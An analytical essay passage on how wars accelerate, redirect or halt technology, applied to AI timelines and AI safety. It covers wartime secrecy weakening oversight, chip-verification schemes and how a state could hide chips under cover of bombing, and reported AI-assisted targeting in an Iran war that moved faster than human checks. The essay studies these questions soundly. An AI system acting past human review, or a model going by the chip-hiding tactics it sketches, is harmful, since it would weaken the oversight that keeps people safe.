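Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, criticises Ruttan for not comparing these cases with technologies that grew up in peacetime, such as the shipping container. Military money also paid for failures, and it may have locked industries into designs that suited soldiers better than civilians. Brauer suggests that without the First World War people might now travel by airship, which seems unlikely given how slow airships were. The Vanguard rocket, which came from weather research, is a better example. It put an American satellite into orbit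 only six weeks after Wernher von Braun's missile-based rocket launched the country's first. But Brauer's claims about what would have happened in peacetime are guesses too.

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat had better data. They studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that funded the Radiation Laboratory. The agency signed over 2,200 contracts worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, according to *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Gross and Sampat matched these contracts to patent records and compared places and fields that received a lot of money with those that received little.

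Where the money was most concentrated, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level, and then grew for decades. By 1970, American patenting in the agency's main fields was more than 50% higher than patenting in Britain and France. Places with twice as many of the agency's patents in the 1940s had 60–65% more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Gross says the places the agency chose tended to have more patents before the war, but their patenting was not growing faster than elsewhere. The later change in trend is therefore good evidence that the contracts made a difference.

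But a comparison between places can't show whether the whole country gained. If 100 engineers moved from one county to another, the gap between the two would grow by 200, but the country would have no more engineers than before. The comparison with Britain and France helps a little, but both suffered far more war damage, and the American government kept funding many of the same fields during the Cold War. The study is strong evidence that the war redirected American invention and weaker evidence that it increased the total.

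### Defence research without a world war

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) asked whether government research and development (R&D) replaces private R&D or encourages it. They used 23 years of data on 26 industries in mostly rich OECD countries, and data on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments might fund industries that were about to grow anyway, so the economists looked at changes in national defence budgets. When a budget rose after a terrorist attack, for instance, aerospace could expect much more money than textiles, whatever its commercial prospects.

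In "The Intellectual Spoils of War?", Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded R&D. In the American aerospace industry in 2002, about $3 billion of defence R&D led to an estimated $1.9 billion of private R&D, or 64 cents for each public dollar. The effect on productivity was much smaller. They estimate that the one-third rise in American defence R&D between 2001 and 2004 added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

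*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) tracks business-sector productivity for up to 15 years after major changes in American research budgets since the Second World War. Increases in non-defence research eventually raised productivity, with estimated returns of 140–210%, but there was little sign of a lasting gain from defence research. Private R&D also rose after defence increases, but the rise later reversed.

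The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Moretti and colleagues measured effects within industries, while Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for benefits across the whole business sector. Defence budgets also pay mostly for developing products, whereas civilian budgets pay for more basic research, which others can build on. The defence estimates are imprecise, however, and the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear.

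Fieldhouse and Mertens also count NASA as non-defence, and it received most of the extra non-defence money. NASA spent much of it on a space race with the Soviet Union, so their results don't show that rivalry between states is bad for technology. They may show that rivalry helps technology more when states spend the money on a Moon landing than on better missiles.

### What mobilisation did to American factories

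The American war economy is famous for building ships and aircraft at astonishing speed. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, nevertheless argues that manufacturing became less productive. The measure is total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labour and equipment cannot explain:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

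Between 1941 and 1948 manufacturers' capital, including the factories the government built, grew by 6.75% a year, but output per hour hardly grew. The productivity of labor and capital combined therefore fell by 1.4% a year, after rising by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. Field compares 1941 with 1948 because prices and products were close to normal in both years. Only about 5% of America's war spending came before Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

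These rates imply that productivity was 9% lower in 1948 than in 1941, and 27% lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The second figure is much less certain, because growth might have slowed even without the war.

Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, attributes the decline to sudden changes in what factories made, shortages that led companies to hoard supplies, and enemy action. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* reports that Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber by April 1942. Natural rubber was the only strategic material for which the United States had practically no domestic source.

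The economist Robert Gordon argues instead that wartime lessons made American industry permanently more efficient because "people do not forget". *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) replies that most of the lessons concerned particular weapons, which factories soon stopped making. Carmakers had meanwhile lost several years of practice at making cars.

Ilzetzki found in *Learning by Necessity* that larger government orders raised productivity on American aircraft production lines during the war, especially in plants already short of capacity. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, put the productivity gain at 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand.

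Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. Suppose a factory makes cars with an efficiency of 100, then switches to bombers and starts at 50. If it improves by 20% a year, it reaches 86 after three years. An economist who studied only the bomber production would see rapid progress, while one who compared the factory's efficiency with its prewar level would see a decline. When the war ended, the factory would go back to making cars, and much of what its workers had learned would be useless.

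Ruttan could also be right. A war can lead laboratories to develop a technology that matters for decades while making most factories less efficient for several years. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends partly on the time period considered, and a forecast of AI by 2030 leaves little time for the gain to accumulate.

### Lost contacts and secrecy

The First World War divided scientists into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all, conferences stopped, and Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the damage using lists of the world's university scientists and papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

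Citations of the other camp's recent work, relative to research from home, fell by about 85%. Citations of its prewar work did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably missed the new papers rather than refused to cite an enemy. Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had relied on the other camp's best research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

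Deaths in the war and secret work on poison gas don't seem to explain the difference. Scientists who relied on foreign research were no more likely to die, and the result remained when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists. The losses were largest among the most productive scientists and those who depended on the best foreign papers. These figures cover only published science, so they exclude anything scientists achieved on secret military projects.

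Secrecy might similarly limit the benefits of military research, but the evidence is mixed. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) found no significant difference in how fast military and civilian technologies spread, based on patents filed by organisations that work for the armed forces. However, patents are a poor guide to the most secret work, because governments block the publication of inventions they want to hide.

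IEEE-USA InSight suggests public-key encryption, which protects online payments, as a rare direct comparison between military and civilian research, because researchers in both invented it separately at about the same time. The British codebreakers kept their version secret until 1997, and the internet adopted the one that academics had published in the 1970s.

### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases from world-war and more recent programmes. "Home territory" means where the work and its factories were.

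| Case | Stage at the outbreak or attack | Home territory | Source of funds | Secrecy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American microwave radar | Britain had a powerful new transmitter by 1940 | Out of range | Government | Shared with Britain | Much faster |
| German microwave radar | No powerful transmitter | Bombed | Government | Navy hid work from the air force | Fell behind |
| V-2 | In development | Bombed | Army | Secret until captured | Little faster; shaped later rockets |
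| Colossus | Parts tested in telephone research | Bombed, but work continued | Government | About 30 years | Faster, then abandoned |
| ENIAC | Only small electronic calculators | Out of range | Army | Secret until 1946 | Faster |
| Zuse's computers | Early models working | Bombed | Private and public | Little known abroad | Destroyed or delayed |
| British television | On sale to the public | Bombed | BBC | Engineers moved to secret work | Stopped for nearly seven years |
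| American chips in the Cold War | Newly invented by companies | Not attacked | Companies, then military and NASA orders | Companies could sell to civilians | Faster |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1981 | Reactor not yet started | Bombed | Government | Hidden after the attack | Redirected to enrichment |
| Iran's nuclear programme, 2025 | Enrichment plants working | Bombed | Government | Inspectors lost access | Delayed by months or years |
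| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Established business | Attacked | Company | Little | Work moved elsewhere |
| Yandex in Russia, 2026 | Established, but behind in AI | Attacked | Company | New sites kept secret | Services back within weeks; AI training interrupted |

These cases are also well known, so counting the rows marked "faster" would repeat the original mistake. They are more useful for working out why the outcomes differed, especially where two countries tried similar things.

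War tends to accelerate a technology when its main parts already work, the armed forces know what they need, and a lack of money has held it back. American radar met all three conditions. The results also have to come soon enough to be useful. Colossus took about a year from proposal to first job, whereas nobody expected television to help win the war. Factories don't have to be completely safe, as Colossus shows, but they do have to keep their workers and supplies.

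War redirects a technology when the armed forces want something different from what its developers were making. Von Braun's group, for example, wanted to build spacecraft but built missiles. War also redirects a technology when an attack closes off one way of making it, as when Iraq turned to uranium enrichment after an attack destroyed its reactor. The redirected work is more useful later if it has more in common with civilian technology. Chips for missiles had a lot in common with other chips, but experience building bombers was much less useful to a carmaker.

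War halts work on a technology when the staff and equipment are more useful elsewhere, or when the work loses something nobody can replace in time. Extra money doesn't help much with that kind of loss. Amazon and Yandex recovered many of their services because they had other data centres, but an attack on a sole supplier would have been much harder to recover from.

### Which way these conditions point for AI

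Usefulness is the condition for acceleration that AI meets best. AI already works, and companies can improve it within months. A government at war would therefore have little reason to move AI researchers to other work, the way Britain nearly moved its radar researchers in 1940. It might well give them more computing power and ask for quick results.

Extra wartime spending would speed up AI less than it sped up radar. Suppose companies are investing $1 trillion a year in AI and a wartime government adds $100 billion. If private companies responded as American aerospace companies did, they would add another $64 billion, raising total spending by 16%. If chipmakers could increase deliveries by the same percentage, and the world's stock of computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold that year, AI companies would end the year about five weeks ahead of schedule.

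Even five weeks is probably too optimistic for the first year, since AI companies already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that factories can make. Moretti and colleagues explain that public money can displace private research when both need something in fixed supply, such as specialised engineers. A government that bought scarce chips would similarly take many of them from companies. Ruttan's main reason for relying on the military, that private investors are too impatient, is also weaker for AI now that investors are spending so much on it.

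Military demand would probably redirect AI development instead of speeding it up overall, unless the armed forces mainly want general models rather than simple drones. Even then, AI companies would lose some of the benefit if they had to build special versions for classified networks.

A war that reaches East Asia would very likely delay AI progress by disrupting the supply of chips. The United States has the greatest need for advanced chips but makes few of them, as was true of rubber in 1942. It could prepare for the loss of rubber by stockpiling it, growing another plant or making a synthetic substitute. Similarly, the chips AI companies already own serve as a stockpile, and TSMC's Arizona factories are a partial substitute. But AI companies need growing numbers of chips to keep up their rate of progress, whereas synthetic rubber did not have to improve every year. A year with 80% fewer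 new chips would set them back about nine months, far more than the five weeks that the extra money might gain.

Losing contact between researchers in warring countries would probably slow AI too, though less than it slowed biochemistry. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, while the biochemists published almost everything. A war between the United States and China would do more harm to whichever country was learning more from the other, which is probably China while American companies lead. American companies would still lose access to ideas from Chinese papers and openly released models.

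War would probably change the direction of AI development more than its speed, unless it cut off the supply of chips. The shortage would then probably outweigh the war's other effects on AI, at least while progress still depended on new chips. Acceleration is most likely when governments fear a war but aren't fighting one, as in the Cold War, because they can pay for research without losing factories or suppliers.

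## What war would do to AI safety

War would probably weaken AI safety work while the fighting lasted. This work aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and it includes testing models for dangerous abilities, finding out why they misbehave and holding back models that fail the tests. War could also delay AI by years, but the delay would make AI safer only if researchers still had the staff, chips and model access they needed to use the time.

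### Lost safeguards and extra time

A government that expected a new AI model to shorten a war would also expect more people to die if it delayed the model to fix a fault, so it would accept more faults than a company that would only lose some sales. It might also move safety researchers to weapons work and classify the model, which would shut out independent testers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that if leaders recognized the importance of AGI in the middle of a war, there could be assassinations and "little room for safety research", and even less for coordination between the two sides.

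War could also help AI safety. A chip shortage would slow the companies building AI and give safety researchers time to catch up. Tighter security would make models harder to steal, and in AI 2027 theft keeps China in the race. A frightening war might also push governments into agreements they had refused in peacetime.

Whether a delay helps depends on how much safety research continues. Suppose AGI is T years away, a war delays it by d years, and safety research runs at a fraction f of its normal speed until AGI arrives. Researchers get more done than they would have in peacetime only if f × (T + d) is greater than T.

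If AGI is two years away, a five-month delay from a blockade of Taiwan helps only if safety research keeps at least 83% of its normal speed. The threshold is 62% for a 15-month delay and 33% for a four-year delay. The worst war for safety is therefore one that disrupts oversight but barely slows AI. A delay is also less useful if it comes before advanced models exist, because researchers can study some problems only in those models.

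### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a secret wartime AI programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, limited most workers to the information they needed for their own jobs. As a result, staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know how much enriched uranium they could safely keep in one place, and a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, noticed that they were storing it dangerously.

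Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the risk. Feynman later recalled that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the process worked. Secrecy had created the hazard, but insiders found it and had enough influence to make the army change the rule.

Insiders also had to judge the project's most extreme risk. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated correctly that it would not, but Los Alamos issued the full written analysis only in August 1946, a year after the first bombs. In 1954 American weapons scientists miscalculated the power of the Castle Bravo test because they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, and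 its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Outsiders could not have checked either calculation beforehand.

The Manhattan Project's security was better at keeping out overseers than spies. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, agreed not to look into it. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for years.

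The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after that fear had gone. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, but almost nobody followed him. In July 1945, about 70 scientists signed a petition urging Truman to hold back from using the bomb on Japan. It went through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Safety researchers inside a secret AI project could face the same difficulty if their warnings had to pass through the people running it.

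### The Baruch Plan

The bombing of Hiroshima was about as large a shock as a new technology can cause, and within a year it led to a serious proposal for international control. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium mining and every dangerous stage of nuclear work. The authority would inspect countries freely, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

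The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bomb banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. That would have required the United States to disarm before it could check on anyone else, while the American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

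The United States and the Soviet Union had just won a war as allies, so the failure of the Baruch Plan counts against the hope that a shock will be enough to produce an agreement. A deal on AI would have some advantages over Baruch's, since China already has advanced AI companies and both sides could slow down at the same time. But the problem of who goes first would return if one country came out of a war with most of the working chips.

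The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which stopped short of war, did more for arms control. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Governments also needed scientists to tell them which tests they could detect. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that governments will need similar help from AI laboratories. Wartime secrecy would make that help harder to give, at least to another country.

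### Claude, Maven and the Minab school

The war on Iran provides more recent evidence, though about military targeting rather than superintelligence. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence, then suggests targets and ways to attack them, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven has included Claude since late 2024.

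Reports differ on how much Claude did. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises press reports that the combined system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, mainly scanning and summarising documents.

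The military had good reasons to want these tools. An American commander credited AI with cutting the time intelligence took to reach aircraft from 20–30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, but Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven had let the process move faster than people could check it.

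One of the first day's targets was a girls' school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though some other counts are higher. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two.

Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images and that the base had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. But Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without enough human supervision. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) and other reports described an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed old intelligence and reliance on AI. International Business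 Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites a shortage of staff working to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Both explanations could be partly right. People had left an error in the records, and a faster process with fewer checks made it less likely that anyone would catch it. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs the war, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. To check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, ten people would have had nearly five minutes for each target, and one person 29 seconds.

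More AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that software can compare old and new satellite images, and even an internet search could have found the school. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. A government buying more advanced AI during a war might be just as slow to ask for safety features.

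The war did not cause the staff cuts, since the Pentagon had already ended its civilian-protection programme in 2025, as Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The war may have reversed some of the damage. By August the Pentagon was moving to restore as many as half of the posts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026). This somewhat supports the idea that shocks lead to better safeguards, but the Pentagon's move came five months after the strike.

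Outside oversight has fared worse. Members of Congress demanded the findings on Minab in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not released them in late November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. If a developer cannot find out how the military used its model, it cannot tell whether the model contributed to a mistake, or fix the model if it did.

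### Did AI companies change their rules?

The clearest change was in which companies the Pentagon would work with. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The government later barred the company because it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon then recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

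The war probably did not start this dispute, since the university already described the ban as recent on 5 March, five days after the first strikes. The fighting kept Claude in use for longer. Responsible Statecraft reports that Claude was so central to targeting that the military would not phase it out until it had a replacement.

Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work, which shows how little one company's limits can achieve if the government can turn to its competitors. The episode does not show that war led any company to loosen its rules, since Klare does not report what terms the replacements accepted.

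Military use can also help a company resist other kinds of oversight. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the American government defended one of Elon Musk's data centres in a federal lawsuit partly by pointing out that his company's model, Grok, had helped with strikes on Iran.

### Talks between the United States and China

The war on Iran did not stop the United States and China from discussing AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said they had also agreed that people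 must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

These talks suggest that cooperation on AI can survive some wars. But China was not fighting in Iran. In a war over Taiwan, the two governments might be fighting each other, and any offer to slow down could look like an attempt to gain time.

The promises also required little sacrifice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in 2024 that AI should never launch nuclear weapons, because neither would have considered allowing it. A promise of human control over military AI may be just as easy to make, especially if it permits a person to approve a target in 29 seconds. The incident channel could be more useful in a war. If an AI system attacked something without orders,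 its owner could quickly tell the other side, though this would help only if the other side believed it.

### Could a verified slowdown survive a war?

Proposals such as AI 2040's depend on each country knowing where the other's chips are. Astral Codex Ten argues that inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips, but that a cheating country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. That estimate holds only while the count stays accurate.

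Suppose a war forces inspectors to leave for six months. If the stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 37% of it would have been added while they were away, about 25 times the share they had originally missed. If the war also stopped 80% of new production, that share would be only about 10%. Inspectors would therefore lose track of less computing power in a war that cut off chip supplies than in one that left the factories running.

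Bombing would also let a country claim to have lost chips that it had hidden. If each country reported half of its known chips destroyed but secretly kept a tenth of the chips it reported destroyed, the hidden share of surviving chips would rise from 1.5% to more than 11%. Inspectors had similar doubts about Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes of 2025.

A list of data centres made for inspectors could also be used to choose targets, so after the strikes of 2026 owners may be reluctant to provide one. However, rivals can keep sharing such lists even after a war. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even after fighting in Kargil in 1999. They do not inspect each other's sites, so their arrangement is much less than an AI slowdown would need, but it suggests that a deal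 on AI could usefully include a promise not to attack inspected data centres.

Negotiators could also decide in advance what would happen if fighting broke out. Inspectors from neutral countries might be able to stay when American and Chinese ones had to leave. Monitoring equipment could keep recording while nobody was there, for inspectors to check when they returned. Neither measure would stop a government from deliberately breaking the deal, but both could keep a war fought for other reasons from ending the deal by accident.

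### What scenario authors could add

The easiest improvement is to add a sentence or two next to the headline date, such as these with illustrative numbers: "Our median is 2030 if no war disrupts the supply of chips. We think there is a 15% chance that one will, in which case our median would be 2033." An author who doesn't want to estimate the risk can still state the assumption that no such war occurs, preferably in the main text.

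A short branch would take a little more work. The author could keep the same technical assumptions and add one war with causes unrelated to AI, starting before AI takes over most AI research. Without describing the battles, a page would be enough to cover how many chips are lost and for how long, which country leads afterwards and when AGI arrives. The branch should continue until the chip supply has recovered.

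The same page should cover safety during the war, including whether independent testers still have access to new models and whether inspectors can still visit data centres. These details are worth adding even if the war leaves the dates unchanged, as the war on Iran apparently has. If the scenario recommends a slowdown, the author could also explain what each government would do in the first week of a war and what it would take to restart inspections afterwards.
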